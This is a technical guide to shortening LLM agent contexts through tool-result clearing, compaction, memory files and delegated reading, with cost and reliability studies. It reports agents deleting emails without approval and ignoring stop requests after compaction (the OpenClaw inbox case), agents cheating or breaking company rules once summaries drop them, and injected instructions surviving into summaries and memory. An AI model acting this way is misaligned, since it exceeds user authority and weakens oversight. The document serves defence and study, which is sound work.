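### Limiting what tools return

A mail search can return the sender, date and subject of each email and let the agent open the one it needs. A file reader can return one page at a time. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limited each tool result to 25,000 tokens by default. A tool that cuts its output short should report how much is missing, or the agent may treat a partial result as complete.

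If the task requires a calculation over many records, the model can write a program that calls the tools and returns only the result. Anthropic gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, over 2,000 expense entries would enter the context. The program adds them up outside the model and returns two or three names. On the company's own research tasks, this method cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on a test of internal knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

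An instruction hidden in one of those expense entries doesn't reach the model unless the program returns the entry's text. But the model also can't detect anything the program doesn't look for, such as two claims for the same flight.

### Clearing old tool results

Tool-result clearing deletes old outputs but keeps the record of which tools the agent called. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the provider's server does this by default when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It replaces the oldest results with short placeholders and keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results. The developer can change both numbers, exempt particular tools, and set a minimum amount to clear so that the server doesn't invalidate the cache to remove only a few tokens.

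The application keeps the complete history, but the model has to call the tool again to see a cleared result. This works for a stored file but not for a web page that has changed since the first call.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared hiding old tool outputs with summarising them. The experiments used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent in which tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average step. The agent worked on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 steps for each. One version hid outputs more than ten steps old. Another had a model summarise 21 steps at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

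| Model | Everything kept | Old outputs hidden | Old steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

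Hiding outputs was the cheapest option in four of the five setups, and its solve rate was about the same as that of summarising or higher. Lindenbauer and colleagues report that both methods lowered the solve rate by a statistically significant amount for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which contradicts their conclusion that neither method significantly lowers it.

Summaries cost more partly because a model has to write them, which accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. Agents also tended to work for longer after a summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with hidden outputs, perhaps because a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop.

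The best settings depend on the agent program. Hiding everything older than ten steps worked well in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, another coding agent, which needed a window of 58 steps. A combined method that hid old outputs from the start and summarised 43 steps at a time cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone. The savings disappeared when it summarised 21 steps at a time, and the researchers tried the combined method on only 50 problems.

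In September 2025, Anthropic published test results for its own context editing and memory features. On an internal test of search agents, context editing improved performance by 29% over the baseline, or 39% when combined with a memory tool. In a 100-turn web-search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of room. Almost any way of freeing space would help agents that run out of room, so the web-search result is weak evidence of how context editing affects sessions that fit in the window.

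### Compaction

Clearing slows the growth of a context without stopping it, because the messages and tool calls remain. Compaction can keep the context below a fixed size:

1. The context reaches a threshold, or the developer requests compaction.
2. A model, usually the one doing the task, reads the session and writes a summary of the task, the progress so far and the next steps.
3. The agent program starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and sometimes the last few turns.
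4. The agent continues from there.

In Anthropic's example, a session of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. The defaults below come from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

| Feature | Default trigger | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compaction on demand | None (the developer requests it) | Summary and, if the developer chooses, recent turns |
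| Anthropic, compaction at a threshold | 150,000 tokens in May 2026 (minimum 50,000) | Summary |
| Anthropic, compaction in the developer's own program | 100,000 tokens | Summary |
| OpenAI, automatic compaction | Set by the developer (200,000 in OpenAI's example) | Encrypted summary |
| Inspect, automatic compaction | 90% of the window | Depends on the method |

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends the on-demand version, which can keep recent turns word for word and write the summary in the background while the agent works. A developer can also supply a summary prompt, but Anthropic's *Compaction* says it replaces the default prompt entirely, so any useful instructions in the default have to be repeated. OpenAI's summaries are not meant for people to read, so an operator can find out what a summary omitted only by testing the agent afterwards. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a useful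 precaution in Inspect, which warns the model to save important content to memory before compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough comparison so far, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They tested five methods in the same coding agent, OpenCode, on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, moving the start of compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 38% on the research papers when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 60% when it started at 260,000 or later.

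No method clearly beat an ordinary summary, and some did worse. The table shows the research-paper scores at the 160,000-token threshold.

| Change to the ordinary summary | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 (59% without the change) | GPT-5.3-Codex (38% without the change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool outputs removed as well | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Full history also saved to a file | No clear change | No clear change | 24% |
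| Earlier reasoning removed before summarising | No clear change | 43% | No clear change |
| Summary written by Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear change | 43% | 18% |

The scores come from three papers with two runs each, so only the largest differences mean much. The study also compares ways of compacting only with each other, not with a session that never compacts. An operator considering a cheaper summariser should still test it with the model that will read the summaries, because Haiku's summaries worked for Opus, which comes from the same company, but seemed to harm both OpenAI models. A good score also doesn't show that the summary kept the user's rules.

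Long sessions are hard to summarise well. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens produces short and inconsistent summaries. Salle and colleagues nevertheless found no benefit from compacting early, when there is less to summarise.

Summaries can also contain things that never happened. Most of the 29 compaction prompts surveyed in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) call for decisions and next steps, and afterwards the agent can't tell a plan the summariser wrote from an established fact. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the history before the history is discarded, and deleting unsupported entries.

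### Moving state to files

An agent can write what it needs to a file and read it back later. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model requests each file operation and the developer's application carries it out, so the notes stay on the developer's systems. The model checks its memory directory before it starts a task. If tool-result clearing is also on, the model gets a warning shortly before the context reaches the clearing threshold, so it can save what it still needs.

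In the September 2025 test, memory and clearing together did about 8% better than clearing alone (1.39/1.29). The notes have to be selective to be useful. Saving the entire history to a file didn't help any model in Salle and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because searching a huge log is hardly easier than reading a long context. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its automatic notes, whichever comes first.

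Notes can also replace a separate summary. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, a blog post by finisky, describes a background process that keeps notes throughout a session. When compaction is due, these notes are used so that the agent doesn't have to wait for a model to write a summary.

Storing notes in files doesn't by itself reduce exposure to untrusted content. If the agent copies an injected instruction into its notes, the instruction re-enters the context whenever the agent reads them.

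### Delegating the reading

In delegated reading, the main model sends a question and the document's location to a separate model call, which reads the document in its own context and returns a short result. The main context grows by a few hundred tokens, and the main model can send another question if the result isn't enough.

Adding a 50,000-token document to Claude Fable 5.2's cache costs 50 cents. Having Claude Haiku 5.5 read it instead and return 500 tokens costs about one cent, including adding the result to Fable's cache. The delay depends on how long the second call takes, though several reading models can process different documents at once. The main model doesn't receive the untrusted text, but an injection could still reach it through a free-text result, so CaMeL's limits on the reading model are useful here too.

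Alex Zhang and colleagues tested a thorough version in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). Their system stores the input outside the model, and the model examines it with code and calls itself on selected parts. With GPT-5, the system scored about 91% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding answers in a collection of documents, and 58% on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line. Salle and colleagues cite scores of 70.5% and 0.1% for a compaction agent built on the same model. Compaction fails on OOLONG-Pairs because a short summary can't hold all the information needed to answer.

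In both tests the long input was there from the start, unlike in a session where the agent produces most of the text itself. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is closer to that case. A lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents only about four times as many, so part of the gain may come from reading more.

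### Learned prompt compression

LLMLingua, which Huiqiang Jiang and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023, shortens a prompt by deleting individual tokens. A small model estimates how predictable each token is from the text before it, and the program removes the most predictable ones. On school mathematics problems, it made prompts up to 20 times shorter, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Much of the deleted text came from worked examples, where missing words probably do less harm than they would in a contract.

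LongLLMLingua, from the same year, also accounts for how relevant each passage is to the question. LLMLingua-2 (2024) uses a small classifier trained on texts that GPT-4 had shortened, and compresses three to six times faster than earlier methods.

Cheap caching has removed much of the reason to use these tools. Suppose a program shortens a 20,000-token manual to 5,000 tokens in a different way for each question. The provider can't cache the result, so reading it with Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents each time, while reading the full manual from the cache costs 0.4 cents. Compression makes more sense for long texts that the model reads once, as long as the exact wording doesn't matter.

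More recent work trains the agent to write better summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes compaction part of the agent's training, after finding that success depends heavily on the quality of the summary. *RECAP* (2026) trains the agent's summaries and actions together and reports better results with fewer tool calls and tokens. Customers of closed models have to rely on the developer for this training.

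### What to remove from 150,000 tokens

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 has 150,000 tokens in its context, with context editing off. Old tool results take up 90,000 tokens, tool definitions 20,000, instructions and decisions 10,000, and the documents it is working on 30,000.

| Part | Before | What to do | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool results | 90,000 | Note any facts still needed, then clear | 1,000 |
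| Tool definitions | 20,000 | Keep the few most-used tools and load the rest on demand | 3,000 |
| Instructions and decisions | 10,000 | Keep word for word | 10,000 |
| Current documents | 30,000 | Keep word for word while in use | 30,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | | 44,000 |

Old tool results should go first because they are the largest part of the context, the agent can fetch most of them again, and outsiders may have written much of them. Before clearing them, the agent should write down anything it can't fetch again, such as the output of a test on code that has since changed. The operator also has to protect the current documents. If the agent opened them with a tool, the default setting treats them as tool results and keeps only the last three results, so the operator should raise that number or exempt the tool that reads them.

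The operator can remove the tool definitions in the same step, so that the provider has to store the prompt again only once instead of twice. Ideally, the operator would have set up tool search before the session began.

Together, the changes reduce the text that outsiders could have written from as much as 120,000 tokens to about 31,000. The cost of an uncached request falls from $1.20 to $0.35. Based on Epoch AI's results for Claude Sonnet 5, a model of that speed would start answering an uncached prompt after about 1.1 seconds instead of 2.4. With caching, each request costs only about $0.02 less, and storing the new prompt costs $0.44, so accuracy and lower exposure to prompt injection are better reasons for the changes than money.

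The 10,000 tokens of instructions and decisions are the worst part to shorten. Summarizing them in 2,000 tokens would save less than a fifth of a cent per cached request and could lose a rule that appears nowhere else. The user's prohibitions and limits on what the agent may do should stay exactly as written. So should addresses, amounts, dates, file names, decisions and their reasons, and any passage the agent is about to quote or edit.

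If the session keeps growing, the operator can clear tool results again and compact only when the conversation itself becomes long. The rules should be in the system prompt before compaction, because the agent program normally sends that prompt again afterward. A rule in an ordinary message stays in the context only if the summary repeats it or the program puts the message back.

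## Recognising when shortening the context backfires

Shortening a context can raise costs, remove information the task needs, drop a limit the user set, give third-party text more authority than it had, or erase the record of what the agent did. The token count falls in every case, so an operator who monitors only that count will miss these problems.

### Paying more for a shorter prompt

Prompt caching reuses only the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so deleting text from the middle also invalidates the cache for everything after it. Suppose a prompt has 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, then 100,000 of old tool results, then 180,000 of later conversation. If the operator deletes the tool results, the provider can still read the first 20,000 tokens from the cache, but it has to process and cache the last 180,000 again.

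Let *T* be the number of tokens removed and *S* the number after the edit, with *w* and *r* again the write and read rates as multiples of the input rate. The next request pays *S*·*w* for the later text instead of *S*·*r*, so the cut costs an extra *S*(*w* − *r*) once. It saves *T*·*r* on that request and on each one after it. The number of requests needed to break even is therefore:

*S*(*w* − *r*) / (*T*·*r*)

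The table gives the result for the example at the rates of several current models, leaving out any storage fee.

| Model | *w* | *r* | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, up to 272,000 tokens | 1.25 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 0.05 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.25 | 0.05 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, one-hour cache | 2 | 0.025 | 142 |

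On Fable 5.2, writing the text after a cut to the cache again costs $1.76 more than reading it from the cache. Each request then saves 2 cents, so the cut takes 88 requests to pay for itself. If every request adds 10,000 tokens, the prompt outgrows the million-token window before then. Such cuts save money less often as cache reads get cheaper.

The ratio of *S* to *T* matters as much as the prices. The clean-up at the end of the previous section removed 106,000 tokens and left 44,000 to write again, so it breaks even after about 20 requests on Fable 5.2. The minimum amount in Anthropic's tool-result clearing rules out cuts that remove too little to pay off.

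Cutting text from the end of the prompt costs nothing, because *S* is zero. Claude Code's rewind command does this by returning the conversation to an earlier turn. Anthropic explains that the provider already has that shorter prompt in its cache.

If the cache has expired, the provider has to write the whole prompt to it again even if nothing is removed, so removing 100,000 tokens saves $1.00 on the next Fable 5.2 request. The first request after a long break is therefore a good time to clear old text.

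A cut can pay off much sooner if it takes the prompt below a price threshold. GPT-6 Astra has higher rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and the cut in the example shortens the prompt from 300,000 tokens to 200,000. This lowers the cost of cache reads from 60 cents to 20 cents for each later request, so the cut breaks even after about 5 requests, compared with 21 if the rates stayed the same.

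Compaction usually pays for itself quickly because so little text has to be cached again. With a warm cache, Fable 5.2 can read the 300,000-token history for 6 cents, write a 3,000-token summary for 12 cents and cache the summary for 3 cents. Each later request saves about 5.5 cents, so compaction breaks even after four requests. With an expired cache, reading the history costs $2.40, but continuing without compaction would mean caching the full prompt again for $3.00.

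Many cache losses come from changes people don't usually think of as edits. In Claude Code, switching models or turning on fast mode starts a new cache, as does changing the reasoning effort on most models. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, an account of building the agent Manus, Ji (2025) points out that some programming languages don't write a data record's fields in a fixed order, so the same record can produce different text in the next request.

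*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a changing first line raises costs. The study ran web-research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt, using 40 sessions for each model and setting. In one setting, a new random identifier at the top of each request prevented all caching. Those sessions cost about five times as much as sessions with caching when run on GPT-5.2, and 1.7 times as much on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

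Caching only the system prompt saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, because the system prompt made up so much of the input. In an agent like this, editing the later conversation therefore loses little of the savings from caching. It loses much more in a long session, where most of the prompt is conversation.

The usage report shows the share of input read from the cache. After the context is shortened, this share should drop for one request and then recover. If it stays low, something near the top of the prompt is changing with every request.

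On Anthropic's newest models, editing the history in one's own program carries another risk, because changing an earlier turn can invalidate the hidden reasoning in every later turn. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, Anthropic's interface rejects requests that contain invalidated reasoning, unless the developer has chosen to have that reasoning dropped. Clearing context on Anthropic's server avoids this problem.

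### Losing what the task needs

In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code raised costs and lost information. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March that deleted old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cache had expired by then, so the deletion should have saved money, but the bug made the program repeat it on every later turn.

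The model kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier choices. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also caused cache misses, which Anthropic thinks explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. The change had passed code review and automated tests, and the company needed more than a week to find the bug, which it fixed on 10 April. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so it makes sense to include resumed sessions in any test of a shortening method.

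Failed attempts are easy to delete by mistake because they look like clutter. Ji advises keeping them in the context, along with their error messages, because they make the model less likely to repeat the same action. Ji bases this advice on experience with Manus and gives no measurements. Keeping many similar records is also risky, because models copy patterns in their context. When Manus reviewed 20 résumés in a row, it often started repeating similar actions. One clear record of each failure is probably better than ten similar error logs. Rewinding a session also deletes failed attempts, so an operator who does this should leave a line about what didn't work.

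Repeated tool calls are the clearest sign that the agent still needed a result that was removed. They also cost money, because the provider has to process and store the fetched text again. Deleting a result that the agent will need again loses money if the next use comes within *w*/*r* requests, which is 50 for Fable 5.2 but only 12 or 13 for a model with reads priced at 10%. Ji's team removes a web page only if its address stays in the context, and a file only if its path does. The agent can then retrieve what was removed, provided the page hasn't changed.

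Retrieval failures are harder to notice, because the model may answer confidently from the passages it received. The risk of missing a passage grows with the number a question needs. If a search finds each needed passage 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all of them 60% of the time when there are 10 and 36% when there are 20. A question such as "which clauses in this contract conflict?" may need nearly every clause. The remedy for such questions is to send the model the whole document, or to have a program or several readers go through all of it.

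Compaction failed on the OOLONG-Pairs test for the same reason. Anthropic also advises against compaction in its documentation for tasks that need exact recall of early details or of the state of many variables.

Shortening the context can also hurt tasks that depend on many examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that hundreds of worked examples in the prompt often gave better results than a handful. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the gain may differ for current models. Comparing scores before and after removing examples can show whether the shorter prompt performs worse.

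Fuller context has also worked better in long agent sessions, though not for every model. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on research papers when compaction started early, and Salle and colleagues found that its scores began to fall after about eight compactions in a run. After 16 or more, its scores were roughly 10 points below its average for the same task. GPT-5.4's scores did not fall this way after 16 or more compactions. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have been trained more on continuing from summaries, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

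Salle and colleagues also argue that the benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is. The goal in these tests never changes, and the agent's work stays in files, so it can reread most of what a summary leaves out. But a user's instructions often exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover them if the summary omits them.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported losing an instruction in this way. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted on Willison's blog). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process. It began deleting emails and kept going while she sent several messages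 telling it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she reportedly had to end the program on the computer running it.

Compaction is the likely cause, but this isn't certain because the account comes from one user and no copy of the summary is public. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She said she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop. She sent those after the compaction, so ignoring them was a separate failure.

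In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation was plausible. They gave an inbox and nearly the same instruction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

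The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the agent's task was to suggest deletions, but the summary changed it to deleting promotional emails.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. It isn't a reliable safeguard, perhaps because the rest of the summary still described deletion as the task.

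### How often limits survive a summary

Other studies agree that summaries lose users' limits, but their rates vary widely.

| Test | What wrote the summary | Limits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one limit added to a long context | Average of the methods tested | 17% |
| The same, with 220,000 tokens | GPT-5.4-mini | 7% to 98%, depending on the type of session |
| Wang and colleagues, limits in real software requests | The best of the methods tested | 29% |
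| Salle and colleagues, three rules against cheating | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
| The same | GPT-5.4 | 41% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, things not to do or touch in real coding sessions | Claude Code | 63% |

The 17% average is probably too pessimistic for a leading model. It includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing, and most of the others used open models. The added limits also had little to do with the rest of the conversation. The real coding sessions better reflect ordinary use, but there were only 44, and a language model did the judging. With a judge from another model family, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

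Summaries lose some types of instruction much more often than others. In those sessions, they lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps what is needed to continue the task. The model can continue without a prohibition, but not correctly. Their summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, so asking for them isn't enough to preserve them.

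Losses also add up, because each new summary builds on the last one. On average, 0.9 of the three rules against cheating were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and about 2.7 after the thirtieth. But the agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows more directly that losing a rule changes behaviour. Seven models received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and were later asked for something it forbade. They never broke the rule while it was in view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. A further check covered five of the models and included some runs with deliberate interference. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary left it out.

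Chen also ruled out length as the cause for one model, GLM-5.1. It never broke the rule when given the full context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. Three different agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4 did. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. Very short summaries also lose the rule more often. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

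Compaction weakens rules much less when the model's own training supports them. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules but by only 6 for requests such as disclosing someone's social security number or deleting a production database. A test that uses only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

### Keeping a limit in force

The most effective remedy is to keep rules out of the text that compaction rewrites. In Chen's tests, a rule in the system message survived compaction every time. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction, and by 45 points when it was a memory entry.

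Users usually can't edit the system message, but the program can keep their rules in a separate list and add it back to the context after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It took about 47 tokens per rule and brought violations back to zero in the ordinary compaction tests. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed.

The program first has to recognise the limits. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction into a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the limits, depending on the type of session. Agents then chose the permitted option 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without the list, which is close to guessing because each case had only two options.

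A list that misses one limit in ten still needs a person to check it. Showing the user the current list would let them add what is missing. How users phrase a limit makes less difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it helped to call the limit important, to say that it applied to the rest of the session or to repeat it, but none of these made summaries reliable.

Pinning keeps a rule in the context, but the model can still fail to follow it. For actions that are hard to undo, the program itself should block them until the user approves. If OpenClaw's delete function had required a click from Yue, the agent could not have deleted any emails on its own, even after it lost the instruction.

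### Injected text that outlives its source

Compaction can also keep text that it should have dropped. Suppose a stranger sends an email asking for replies to go to a second address. In the original context, the request is inside a tool result, with the sender's name above it. A summary might list the second address among the next steps and leave out who asked for it. The agent program then replaces the conversation with the summary, and nothing in the context distinguishes the stranger's request from the user's.

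Deleting the original email at that point doesn't help, and it makes the problem harder to find because the summary is the only trace of the email left in the context.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) that injected instructions can last beyond a session. In its demonstration, an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service read a web page containing injected instructions and included them in the summary it stored as memory. The agent loaded that memory in later sessions and followed the instructions. The demonstration doesn't show how often this would happen.

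*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes tests in which an agent merges stored memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but lost the restrictions that came with its source. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority stopped the unauthorised actions that this loss caused.

The label has to come from the program, which knows which tool returned the text, because an attacker can forge any label inside the text itself. Labelling a whole summary also works badly, since a single untrusted email can make everything in it untrusted, including the user's own instructions. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, or recording a source for each statement. Replacing old tool results with placeholders avoids the problem because it removes the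 results without rewriting them.

An operator can look for this failure by comparing each instruction in a summary or memory file with the user's messages. Any instruction that doesn't come from those messages is suspect. If an agent may have read an injected instruction, the operator has to clear the conversation and also check the agent's notes, memory and any summary made since then.

When people run their own models, text removed from the request can still affect the output if the server doesn't clear it from the KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open models in which the server kept part of the cache after the agent had abandoned a line of work. The discarded text changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed the problem every time. The problem is most likely on servers that keep a session open between requests, and less likely with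 ordinary prompt caching, which reuses only text that matches exactly.

### Losing the record

After an agent has done something wrong, a reviewer needs to know what was in its context when it acted. A summary written later can't show this, because it may leave out the email that misled the agent or the rule the agent broke, and it may describe the action as part of the plan. An automatic monitor that receives only the current context has the same problem. It can't determine whether the user approved a deletion if compaction replaced the part of the context where the approval would have appeared.

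Even complete logs are hard to use. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, where the best of the first three methods tried identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. In another study they cite, existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included times. A monitor using these logs could flag risky types of action but could not check whether anyone had authorised the actions.

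Whether the original history is kept depends on where the context is shortened. With Anthropic's server-side clearing, the developer's program keeps the full history, and each response includes the number of tool results and tokens the server cleared. Compaction in the developer's own program replaces the message history, so the program has to save a copy first. The saved copy matters even more when a provider's summary is encrypted, because a reviewer cannot read the summary.

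For each compaction, the record should include:

- the full text before the cut and the summary that replaced it
- the time, and the model and prompt that produced the summary
- the user's limits, with a note of which ones the summary kept
- the source of each tool result
- the approvals in force, with what each one covered

The agent should not be able to edit this record. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing it outside the agent's reach and giving each entry a hash. The hash is a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry, so that later changes show up. In tests on 240 agent runs with planted faults, a version of this system exposed violations that ordinary logs of tool calls missed. The checks that didn't need a model took microseconds.

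Full transcripts can contain private emails, passwords or medical details, so keeping them creates a risk. Encryption, limited access and a fixed deletion date reduce that risk. But if the agent has turned part of a conversation into a lasting memory, the original has to stay available for as long as the memory does, so that people can check where the memory came from.

### Checks before and after a cut

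Most of these failures show up in a few simple measurements, if the operator takes them before the cut as well as after it.

| What to check | Before the cut | After the cut | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | Preview the new length | Read the actual length in the usage report | The prompt soon grows back to its old length |
| Share of input read from the cache | Note the usual share | Follow it for several requests | It doesn't recover after the first request |
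| Repeated tool calls | Count identical calls per task | Count them again | The agent fetches what it has just lost |
| Task success | Run saved tasks with the full context | Run the same tasks with the shorter one | Failures on tasks that depend on early details |
| Standing instructions | Save each one word for word | Search the new context for each | Any of them is missing |

Anthropic's token-counting service can show in advance how much clearing would shorten a prompt, from 70,000 tokens to 25,000 in the company's example. The operator can put such numbers into the break-even formula before deciding whether to clear. In the 300,000-token example, the share of input read from the cache would fall from nearly 100% to 10% on the first request after the cut, then return to nearly 100% on the next.

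The best way for an operator to compare task success is to save some real sessions just before the context is cut and continue each one twice in an isolated copy of the application, once with the full context and once with the shortened one. Some of the follow-up messages should only ask the agent to continue, as in the inbox experiment, and others should ask for something a standing instruction forbids. The operator can then use the paired calculation from the accuracy tests to check whether the difference in task success is larger than chance would produce.

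The check on standing instructions should run after every compaction, because a rule that survived one summary may be missing from the next. Searching for the exact words takes no model call and avoids having to judge whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. If an instruction is missing, the program should check that no later message from the user has changed or withdrawn it, then put it back before the agent makes another tool call. Without that check, restoring an old rule could block something the user has since approved.
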